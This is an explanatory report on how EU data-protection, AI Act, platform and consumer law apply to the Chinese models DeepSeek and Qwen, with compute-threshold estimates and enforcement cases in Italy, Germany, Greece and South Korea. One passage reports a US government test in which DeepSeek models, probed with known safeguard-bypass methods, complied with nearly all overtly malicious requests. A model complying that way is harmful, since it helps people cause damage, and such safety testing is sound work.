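# Do European AI obligations bind Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen in practice?

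## How Chinese models reach Europeans, and which European laws apply

DeepSeek and Qwen are two of the best-known families of AI models made in China, and people and companies across the European Union use both. EU law sets duties for whoever develops such models and offers them in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It therefore covers DeepSeek and Qwen, but their developers have only recently begun to comply, and only in part.

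DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous outside China on 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted a few weeks later in *DeepSeek* that the company offered the model in Europe both as an online app and as a free download. Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Alibaba publishes some Qwen models and keeps others proprietary, and Alibaba Cloud sells access to both kinds on its Qwen Cloud platform. Ducellier (2026), in *IA : « Les modèles chinois s’affirment comme des alternatives »*, reported that Chinese models now process more than half of all tokens (the small units of text in which the industry meters use) consumed worldwide.

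### Four routes into Europe

A Chinese model can reach European users through the developer's app or website, through the developer's paid API (which lets other software send the model prompts and receive answers), as downloadable weights, or as a copy run by another company. The route affects who receives the user's data and who could switch off the service, and therefore whom a European authority can usefully address.

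People who use the DeepSeek app deal directly with a company in China. In its privacy policy of 10 February, DeepSeek (2026) names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. as the data controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. It says it collects, processes and stores the data in China, and uses what users type, among other data, to train and improve its models. The law professor Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that prompts go straight from the user to a server in China, with no European subsidiary in between. For Alibaba's consumer chatbot, Qwen Chat, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* cites a policy under which Alibaba may also use "de-identified user content" to improve its models.

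The developer can turn off its own app everywhere or in one country. DeepSeek suspended its service in South Korea after the privacy regulator intervened, then resumed it within ten weeks. Apple and Google could also remove the app from their stores, but the website would still work.

A European business usually sits between the user and the developer when a model is reached through an API. If an insurer builds a help desk that forwards customers' questions to DeepSeek, for example, DeepSeek treats the insurer as the controller of those customers' data, and DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover them. Alibaba's API has more of a European legal structure. Under the customer agreement of Qwen Cloud (2026), clients in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) sign with Alibaba (Netherlands) B.V., a company with an address in Amsterdam. Qwen Cloud's *Data Processing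 Addendum* (2026) makes Alibaba a processor, a party that handles personal data only on the client's instructions. For data that leaves the EEA for a country without recognised protection, the addendum adds the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, governed by Dutch law, with disputes heard in Dutch courts. A business client of Qwen Cloud thus has a counterparty inside the EU, which a user of DeepSeek's app lacks. The customer agreement still lets Alibaba limit or suspend services at any time, temporarily or permanently, and remove APIs.

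Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights (trained parameters) of an open-weight model and run it without contacting its developer. Prompts then stay on the machine of whoever runs the model. DeepSeek released its models under the MIT licence, a very permissive open-source licence. Deleting the official files would not remove the copies others have made, and Christakis found more than 1,000 derivative models in a search for R1 on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access or licences, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

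Few people own the hardware that the larger models need, so European companies host the models and sell access. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, found Chinese models on offer at OVHcloud and Scaleway in France and at IONOS and Deutsche Telekom in Germany. The university computing centre in Göttingen gives researchers and students DeepSeek and six Qwen models, and the Swiss firms Proton and Infomaniak run their assistants partly on Qwen. On 1 December 2026, the German host Hetzner launched a service that includes GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Hetzner promises in *Open Weight AI Models* to run the model only in European data centres and to store no customer data. Under these arrangements, the host, rather than the Chinese developer, receives the prompts and can end the service.

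Hosting a Chinese model in Europe determines where the data goes but doesn't change the model itself. When Mendès France asked Qwen 3.5, hosted at OVHcloud, about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, it repeated Beijing's line or refused to answer about two-thirds of the time. In 2025, CAISI, an American government test centre, ran DeepSeek's weights locally and tried 17 well-known methods of getting round a model's safeguards. Christakis reports that the DeepSeek models complied with 94 to 100 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models tested. Those DeepSeek models are now more than a year old, but the test shows that a weakness in a model's weights remains wherever the model is hosted.

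### What each law governs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does little to address faults of that kind because it governs how personal data is handled. National authorities such as Italy's Garante enforce it, and it also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU. A company in DeepSeek's position must have a legal basis for using personal data, tell users what it does with the data, honour their rights over it and keep it secure.

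How hard the GDPR is to enforce depends on the route. For downloaded weights and hosted copies, the organisation that handles the prompts is usually in Europe, where its national authority can easily act against it. On the API route, the European business client is responsible for its own users' data. The app route is the only one where enforcement depends entirely on the cooperation of a company with no European office. The GDPR can also apply to training if the training data included personal data. When the Garante first wrote to DeepSeek in January 2025, it asked, among other things, what data the company had used to train its model.

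The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, for payment or free. These duties concern the model itself, so they apply even if a user's prompts stay in Europe.

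Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the GPAI chapter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, lists three groups that can prompt the Commission to act, though none of them can fine a model provider. National market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers, firms that build on a model may complain about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office an alert, after which the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

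The Act also has rules for finished products, such as the requirement that chatbots must now tell people they are talking to a machine. The AI Office and national authorities share the enforcement of these rules. The European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office enforces them where one company provides both the product and the underlying model. That includes DeepSeek's own chatbot, while a chatbot that a Spanish retailer builds on Qwen would normally fall to the Spanish authorities.

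The best-known measures against DeepSeek in 2025, Italy's ban in January and the Berlin data protection commissioner's attempt to have it removed from app stores, were not AI Act cases. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models did not apply until August 2025, and the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, relied on the GDPR, finding that DeepSeek had no representative in the EU and that its storage of data in China breached the rules on security. These cases are good evidence of how DeepSeek responds to European regulators, but not of whether it meets its duties under the AI Act.

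### What a model provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text of the Act as consolidated in July 2026, sets out four duties for every GPAI provider:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
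- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office (the training summary).

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two obligations, though the exemption has important limits for DeepSeek and Qwen. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. All providers must also cooperate with the Commission.

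Providers of systemic-risk models, those capable enough to do damage on a large scale, have heavier duties, even if they release the models' weights openly. The Commission's examples of such damage include chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or of learning that it will. It must evaluate the model, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* quotes the requirement that this include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model against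 intrusion.

Article 54 of the AI Act also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative by written mandate before placing a model on the market, again with an exception for open-source releases. This representative is a person or firm in the EU who answers to the AI Office on the provider's behalf. The role is separate from that of the GDPR representative, a contact for data protection matters that Article 27 of the GDPR requires of companies with no EU establishment. DeepSeek has had a GDPR representative since late May 2025, and its privacy policy now lists Prighter Group in that role. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Prighter's founder Mätzler, mentions that the firm also represents model providers under the AI Act. But the appointment in DeepSeek's privacy policy covers data protection only, so it does not show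 that DeepSeek has an AI Act representative. Similarly, Alibaba's company in Amsterdam signs contracts with cloud customers, but that alone does not make it anyone's representative before the AI Office.

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary text from 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. What a signatory gains is a more predictable regulator, since the Commission has said it will concentrate on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. A provider that stays out has the same duties and must demonstrate some other adequate way of meeting them. (A second code, on the labelling of AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories and is a different document, so a company's name on that list is no evidence about its models.)

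### Dates, powers and fines

The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that day on. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period would cover the original R1 but not models that DeepSeek or Alibaba first offered in Europe after the cut-off. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, did not change the GPAI dates.

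In an answer published for providers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office soon used the mildest of those powers, sending its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. These are formal demands for documents or answers and may precede an investigation. Mätzler reads them as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have either signed the Code or complied by other means.

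The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for a provider with turnover of up to €500 million, but could be far higher for a large group. The Commission can fine a provider just for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to the model.

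In serious cases the Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. DeepSeek or Alibaba could comply for an app or an API by cutting off European users, but neither has the technical means to retrieve weights that a computing centre in Göttingen has already downloaded.

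## What the text of the AI Act requires of DeepSeek and Qwen

The AI Act treats a developer that publishes its model's weights as the provider, even though the developer no longer controls them. Its obligations depend on the licence, the computing power used in training, and whether the European Commission specifically designates the model. The Act gives little detail on how to apply these tests, and most of the detail comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 2026, but the text is dated 18 July 2025 and matches the criteria the firm describes.

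### Free downloads and the EU market

DeepSeek's V4 model family, released on 24 April 2026, is a GPAI model. The Commission generally treats a model as GPAI if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. V4 generates text and was trained with many times that much compute, and DeepSeek (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI model" in the model card.

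Under Article 2, the Act applies to DeepSeek if it places V4 on the EU market. Under Article 3, that means supplying the model there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository and offering it through an API, a cloud service, a web chatbot or an app store. A developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is still its provider, so the provider of V4 is DeepSeek, not Hugging Face, where DeepSeek published the weights.

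DeepSeek sells API access to the same models whose weights it gives away, and Alibaba does the same with its open Qwen models. Both companies would therefore have a weaker case than a university laboratory for arguing that giving weights away is not a commercial activity.

A developer can avoid becoming a provider by excluding the EU, but it must do so "in a clear and unequivocal way". Under the guidelines, if a developer supplies its model to a firm outside the EU, and that firm sells a product containing the model in the EU, the developer counts as the model's provider unless it has ruled out distribution and use there, including inside other firms' products. If it has, the firm that brings the product to the EU becomes the provider instead. That firm would probably owe the full set of duties, since a licence that excludes a whole region is hardly open source in the Act's sense. This exception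 does not help DeepSeek or Alibaba at present, because the MIT licence on DeepSeek's V4 weights has no territorial limit and Alibaba signs up European cloud customers through its Dutch company.

The date of a model's first release in the EU also sets its deadline for compliance. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, while the duties for newer models apply from the day of release. The Commission considers a model to include everything its provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the main run on a huge body of text that gives a model its general abilities. An update from 2026 could therefore keep the 2027 deadline if DeepSeek or Alibaba built it on a model that was already on the EU market before August 2025. DeepSeek pre-trained V4 afresh and released it after that date, so its duties for V4 applied from the first day.

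### What an open-source licence waives

The open-source exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), waives the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint an AI Act representative. Lawmakers reasoned that an open model is already fairly transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the provider respected copyright, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

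To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, so V4's weights easily meet the licensing condition.

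A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the model, for example by offering it only on its own paid platform, or by giving it free to academics while charging businesses. Optional paid services alongside a free download are allowed, so DeepSeek's API doesn't affect the exemption. The guidelines also treat personal data as a kind of payment if users must provide it to access the model. DeepSeek trains on what people type into its app, but anyone can download V4 without using the app, so DeepSeek probably keeps the exemption.

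Alibaba gets no waiver for a Qwen model that it sells only through its API, because customers pay for access and cannot download the model, alter it freely or pass it on. Alibaba must meet all four basic provider duties for such a model and appoint an AI Act representative before offering it in the EU. A downloadable Qwen model can qualify for the waivers if its own licence passes the tests, but those waivers do not extend to Alibaba's proprietary models.

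The waiver of the requirement to appoint an EU representative may matter most in practice. It lets DeepSeek lawfully offer V4 to Europeans without anyone in the EU to answer to the AI Office, provided that V4 is not a systemic-risk model. If it is, DeepSeek loses all three waivers and must also meet the heavier safety duties.

### How close V4 comes to the compute threshold

DeepSeek's model card gives no figure for training compute, but outsiders can estimate how V4 compares with the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the guidelines offer an approximation:

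training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. To count the operations that really take place, one has to adapt the formula and use only the active parameters, those that work on a given token. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek gives the larger version, V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. It pre-trained that version on 33 trillion tokens:

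6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 97 percent of the threshold, so training V4-Pro on about one trillion more tokens would put it over. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

These figures cover only pre-training, but the European Commission wants providers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. That includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even samples the developer discarded. Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any "parent" model whose abilities they distil into the final one.

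The exception for parent models could significantly reduce the compute counted for V4. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. On a natural reading, the exception excludes the compute used to train the specialists, although that training shaped V4's abilities. The final stage counts because it changed V4's own parameters. The pre-training figures alone do not put V4-Pro over the threshold, but it may well have crossed it once DeepSeek adds the compute for the final stage and for generating any private synthetic data.

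The guidelines also allow DeepSeek's estimate to be off by up to 30 percent, which is ten times the gap. DeepSeek could therefore in good faith report a number just under the threshold for a model that was over it. But it has to keep counting after release, because any further training of V4 is treated as part of the same model. Further training is likely, since DeepSeek calls the April release a preview.

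The same formula gives a reference point for Qwen. Two of the worked examples in the guidelines are small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on that many tokens crosses the threshold at about 46 billion active parameters. A mixture-of-experts Qwen model could have several times that many parameters in total and stay below the threshold. Outsiders can do this calculation for a proprietary Qwen model only if Alibaba discloses both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

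Total size therefore does not by itself determine whether a model has systemic-risk duties. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that frontier Chinese models with 70 billion parameters or more owe the full systemic-risk duties, whether or not they are open source, but the guidelines contain no such rule. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in total, four times Huxiu's figure, and is still far below the compute threshold.

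### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the number of registered users and the training compute, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. V4-Pro's total of 1.6 trillion parameters, most of which are excluded from the compute estimate, would weigh in favour of designation.

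DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 led the Commission to reconsider the threshold. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that spring that DeepSeek had shown how to reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks for capability. The law firm thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek, whatever its compute. In February 2026, reviewing the threshold was still among the Commission's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had a lower priority, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

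DeepSeek could argue that V4-Pro does not belong in the systemic-risk class, which is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That standard rises as the field advances, and in *DeepSeek-V4* the company puts V4-Pro roughly three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. A provider whose model has crossed the compute threshold may use such evidence to contest the classification, but the provider bears the burden of proof, and the heavier duties apply while the European Commission decides. The model's safeguards will not count as evidence, because the Commission regards them as part of what the provider must already do.

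The heavier duties start at different times depending on how a model enters the class. If the Commission designates a model for its capabilities or impact, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider, who must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. If a model crosses the compute threshold and its provider doesn't tell the Commission, the duties apply from the day it crossed, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify.

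### European firms that host or modify the models

A European company that hosts V4 or an open Qwen model unchanged does not normally become its provider. The guidelines have no separate rule for such hosts, but placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and the Chinese developer has already done that. If the host builds a chatbot on the model, it is responsible for the chatbot under the Act's rules for finished products, but the duties for the model stay with the developer. For example, the AI Office could not fine a German hosting company if DeepSeek failed to publish a training summary for V4.

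A company that modifies the model may become a provider itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not address who is responsible in that case. The Commission therefore added its own test, under which the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If a Dutch insurer fine-tuned V4-Pro on 10 billion tokens from its claims files, it would use about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the same formula, or 0.03 percent of the original compute. It would have to train on some 11 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original compute. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet this test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

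The limit is much lower if the original developer keeps its training figures secret. If a firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model. For a model with as many active parameters as V4-Pro but outside the systemic-risk class, a third of 10^23 FLOP allows only about 110 billion tokens of extra training. A European customer that trains such a model further could therefore become a provider because the Chinese developer did not disclose its training compute.

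Even then, the European firm is responsible only for what it changed. It has to document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the firm starts from a systemic-risk model and its modification passes the test, the result is presumed to be a systemic-risk model too, and the firm has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

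It is less clear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a proprietary model through the developer's API and never holds the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would point to the developer. In further answers published since then, the AI Office also considers who has operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

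The text of the AI Act shows which companies have which duties, but not whether they comply. For V4-Pro, even the extent of those duties depends on a calculation that DeepSeek makes itself and must report to the Commission only if the total passes the threshold.

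## What happened when European authorities acted against DeepSeek

In 2025 European authorities acted against DeepSeek under laws on data protection, online platforms and consumer rights. DeepSeek met several of their demands, usually late, but it kept its website open to Italians after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop handling their data.

### The Italian order

The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release. The consumer group Altroconsumo had just complained about the service, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users' personal data*. The Garante asked which personal data DeepSeek collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its model and, if that included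 personal data scraped from websites, how DeepSeek had informed both users and non-users of the service. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer, according to the Garante's press release from that day, *IA* (2025).

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still log in. New users could have trouble registering, but only because of what DeepSeek called large-scale malicious attacks on its services. The Garante issued its order the same day, 18 days before the deadline it had set. It called DeepSeek's reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in a second press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

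DeepSeek's claim to be outside the GDPR was weak, but it had some basis. Under the GDPR, a website does not offer a service to people in the EU merely because people in Italy can open it. The Garante considered the matter beyond doubt and gave little reasoning. But DeepSeek had offered its app in the Italian app stores until that week, and it soon stopped acting as if the GDPR did not apply. By 14 February, its privacy policy had a supplement for European users that set out their rights and the legal basis for each use of their data.

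The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order itself, lists six kinds of breach:

- DeepSeek had not properly answered the Garante's questions (Article 31);
- its privacy policy was only in English and left out required information (Articles 12 to 14);
- it did not give a specific legal basis for each use of personal data (Article 6);
- these gaps made it hard for users to exercise their rights (Chapter III);
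- it stored the data in China, in breach of the rules on security (Article 32);
- it had no GDPR representative (Article 27).

The Garante then imposed a "definitive limitation" on DeepSeek's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so the order effectively banned DeepSeek from serving them through its app or website. The order had no end date, although the Garante issued it urgently and opened an investigation at the same time. Ignoring it could lead to GDPR fines and a criminal penalty under Italian law. The Garante addressed the order only to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing, so it did not affect European firms running DeepSeek's models on their own machines.

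According to its annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), the Garante asked the Italian embassy in Beijing to help deliver the order to DeepSeek. The embassy passed it to the Chinese foreign ministry but warned that it could not guarantee the Chinese authorities would deliver it or reply. The Garante inferred from DeepSeek's response that the company had received the order. DeepSeek kept its app out of the Italian app stores but said it was technically unable to block access from Italy. The Garante describes this as partial compliance, though it also reports that the app had disappeared from the stores before the order was issued.

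DeepSeek's technical excuse is hard to reconcile with its promise to Italy's competition authority, later in 2025, to show its terms of use in Italian to anyone with an Italian IP address. A company that can recognise Italian visitors can also refuse them service. Some would get round a block with a VPN, which disguises a user's location, but most casual users would not.

The order still appears to be in force. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators around the world responded to the company, found it in force in January 2026. The Garante's annual report, published later that year, discusses the case but mentions neither a fine nor an end to the order. DeepSeek had a recent example of how to get such a ban lifted. The Garante restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI had improved its privacy notices and let users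 opt out of training. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the earlier breaches, and OpenAI appealed.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June she announced that she had reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, in coordination with her counterparts in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

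Kamp had stronger grounds than the Garante for saying that the GDPR applied. The app stores described the app in German, and people could use it in German, which suggests that DeepSeek meant to reach users in Germany. Kamp said that DeepSeek violated Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which covers transfers of personal data to countries, such as China, whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. A company making such a transfer must provide safeguards, and users must have enforceable rights in the receiving country. Kamp said DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU, where authorities would not be allowed the kind of access that Chinese authorities have.

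The data protection commissioner made her report to the app stores under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The article requires platforms that host other people's content to let anyone report material they believe to be illegal. The platform must examine the report carefully and promptly, but it decides for itself what to do. A platform may take a commissioner's report more seriously than a customer's, but both have the same legal status, so a platform that disagrees with the commissioner's report is not disobeying an order.

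A notice can still put legal pressure on a platform. Platforms are normally not liable for illegal content they do not know about. A notice can end that protection, but only if a diligent platform could recognise the content as illegal without a detailed legal examination. An app that openly sells stolen card numbers would meet that test. Apple and Google would have had to decide how the GDPR applies to a Chinese company's data storage before they could judge DeepSeek, and specialists disagree on that question.

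Neither company removed the app. It was still available in both German stores in January 2026, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*. Christakis and Raj also warn that the method puts private companies almost in the role of judges in GDPR disputes, and that an app could disappear from some EU countries' stores but not others, depending on which authority sends a notice.

### Is it a transfer if the user sends the data?

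Christakis and Raj doubt that Kamp was right to rely on Article 46. That article belongs to Chapter V of the GDPR, which covers transfers of personal data to other countries. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, a transfer occurs only when a company or other organisation subject to the GDPR discloses personal data to a different organisation outside the European Economic Area. A person in Munich who types a prompt into DeepSeek's app gives the data directly to a company in China, without an organisation passing it on. In its first example, the Board says that Chapter V "does not apply" to that situation.

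Even if this objection holds, the rest of the GDPR would still apply to DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj consider the Garante's approach more precise because it treated storage in China as a breach of the security rules in Article 32 rather than relying on Chapter V.

The Berlin commissioner's best answer is that, according to her own announcement, DeepSeek passes users' data to "Chinese data processors", which suggests separate companies working for it. If so, sending data from DeepSeek to a contractor would involve two organisations and would be a transfer under the same three-part test, even if sending it from the user to DeepSeek was not. South Korea's privacy regulator found an arrangement of that kind. DeepSeek had sent the full text of Korean users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company in the group that owns TikTok, until it blocked new transfers on 10 April 2025. That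 finding concerned Korean users and came before Kamp's request, so it does not prove that DeepSeek was doing the same with German data in June. Kamp did not name the processors.

Her worry that Chinese authorities can obtain the data and that users have little legal recourse in China is the same whichever article applies. But the article affects what DeepSeek would have to do. It could argue about encryption and access controls under Article 32, while under Article 46 it would have to show that data in China has protection equivalent to the EU's. Much of that depends on Chinese law, which DeepSeek cannot change. If Berlin had issued a formal order, DeepSeek could have challenged it, and a court could have settled which article applies.

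### The other inquiries

Most of Europe's other authorities asked questions or warned the public. Because DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, no single national authority took the lead, and each could act on its own territory. Ireland's regulator wrote to DeepSeek on 29 January 2025 to ask for information. Croatia's also requested information, and France's said it would question the company. Consumer groups complained to the authorities in Belgium, Portugal and Spain. The Dutch, Polish and Lithuanian authorities urged users to be careful, and Luxembourg's advised people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online service. In February, the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT task force so that national authorities could share information on such cases. The Garante reports that Greece, Austria and France opened investigations and that the task force is still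 discussing DeepSeek. Few results are public, and Christakis and Raj found no information on what followed the Irish request.

Greece's investigation led DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU. The Greek authority opened the investigation on 6 February 2025, after a request from the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, and issued an interim ruling on 21 May. A week later DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter, in Vienna, as its GDPR representative, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. The appointment came almost four months after the Garante had found the lack of a representative to be a breach. Users and authorities now have an EU address to write to, but the appointment gives them no DeepSeek assets or staff in Europe to act against.

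Some governments restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek, which they could enforce without the company's cooperation. Belgium told federal employees to uninstall the app from their work devices, and the Netherlands and the Czech Republic barred it from government use. These were security measures and placed no duties on DeepSeek.

### How much leverage Europe has

DeepSeek's conduct in South Korea is the main evidence that it could have done more in Europe. It launched its app there on 15 January 2025, and the privacy regulator wrote to it on 31 January. On 15 February DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores at the regulator's request, though existing users could keep using it. It appointed a local representative and made further changes while the regulator's inspection continued. By 17 March users could refuse to let DeepSeek train on their prompts, and on 28 March it submitted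 a privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek's terms had already barred children under 14, but it had not checked users' ages until it introduced an age check.

The regulator published its findings on 24 April. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the data it had already passed on, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and strengthen its security. DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, which made them binding, and the regulator planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after it had been withdrawn. European users did not get everything that Korean users got. Christakis and Raj found that DeepSeek's December 2025 privacy policy gave Europeans no clear way to opt out of training, beyond a general right to object.

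Christakis and Raj call this pattern selective engagement. They think DeepSeek took the Korean regulator more seriously because of its record of tough enforcement, and that differences in accountability and market incentives also played a part. They also argue that access to rich Western markets is not enough to make a company comply if it can grow elsewhere. Downloads of DeepSeek rose by 960 percent worldwide in the nine months after R1 appeared. According to Microsoft research they cite, DeepSeek's market share was 89 percent in China and 43 percent in Russia but stayed low in the West.

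The two authors attribute the low Western share to regulatory friction, but this is uncertain. Formal restrictions can explain only part of it, because DeepSeek's app remained available in Germany and its website stayed open to Italians. American chatbots also had a long head start. Whatever the cause, a company with few European users has less to lose by ignoring a European authority, which supports their argument about leverage.

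The Italian competition authority, AGCM, had more success. It also enforces consumer law, and on 2 April 2025 it opened a case over hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. It objected that DeepSeek warned users only with a vague line in English, "for reference only", even when they wrote in Italian. When DeepSeek did not respond to its letter, AGCM published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June. DeepSeek asked to see the case file in late August, and by mid-September it had hired a law firm in Milan, attended a hearing and offered commitments.

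DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) sets out those commitments. The company promised to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, add further warnings to medical, legal and financial answers, translate its terms of use into Italian, and train its staff in Italian consumer law. On 16 December AGCM (2025) made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out and would face a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million if it failed. AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be the first version of the site adapted to any one country. *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), an AGCM press release from 30 April, reported that the warnings were in place and that the authority had obtained similar commitments from Mistral, a French developer.

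One Italian authority was therefore improving how DeepSeek serves Italians while another authority's order forbade DeepSeek to process their data. AGCM and Italy's communications authority, AGCom, also disagreed about who was responsible for the case. AGCom argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine and falls under the DSA, which AGCom enforces. AGCM replied that web search is optional and that the chatbot usually answers from what it learned in training.

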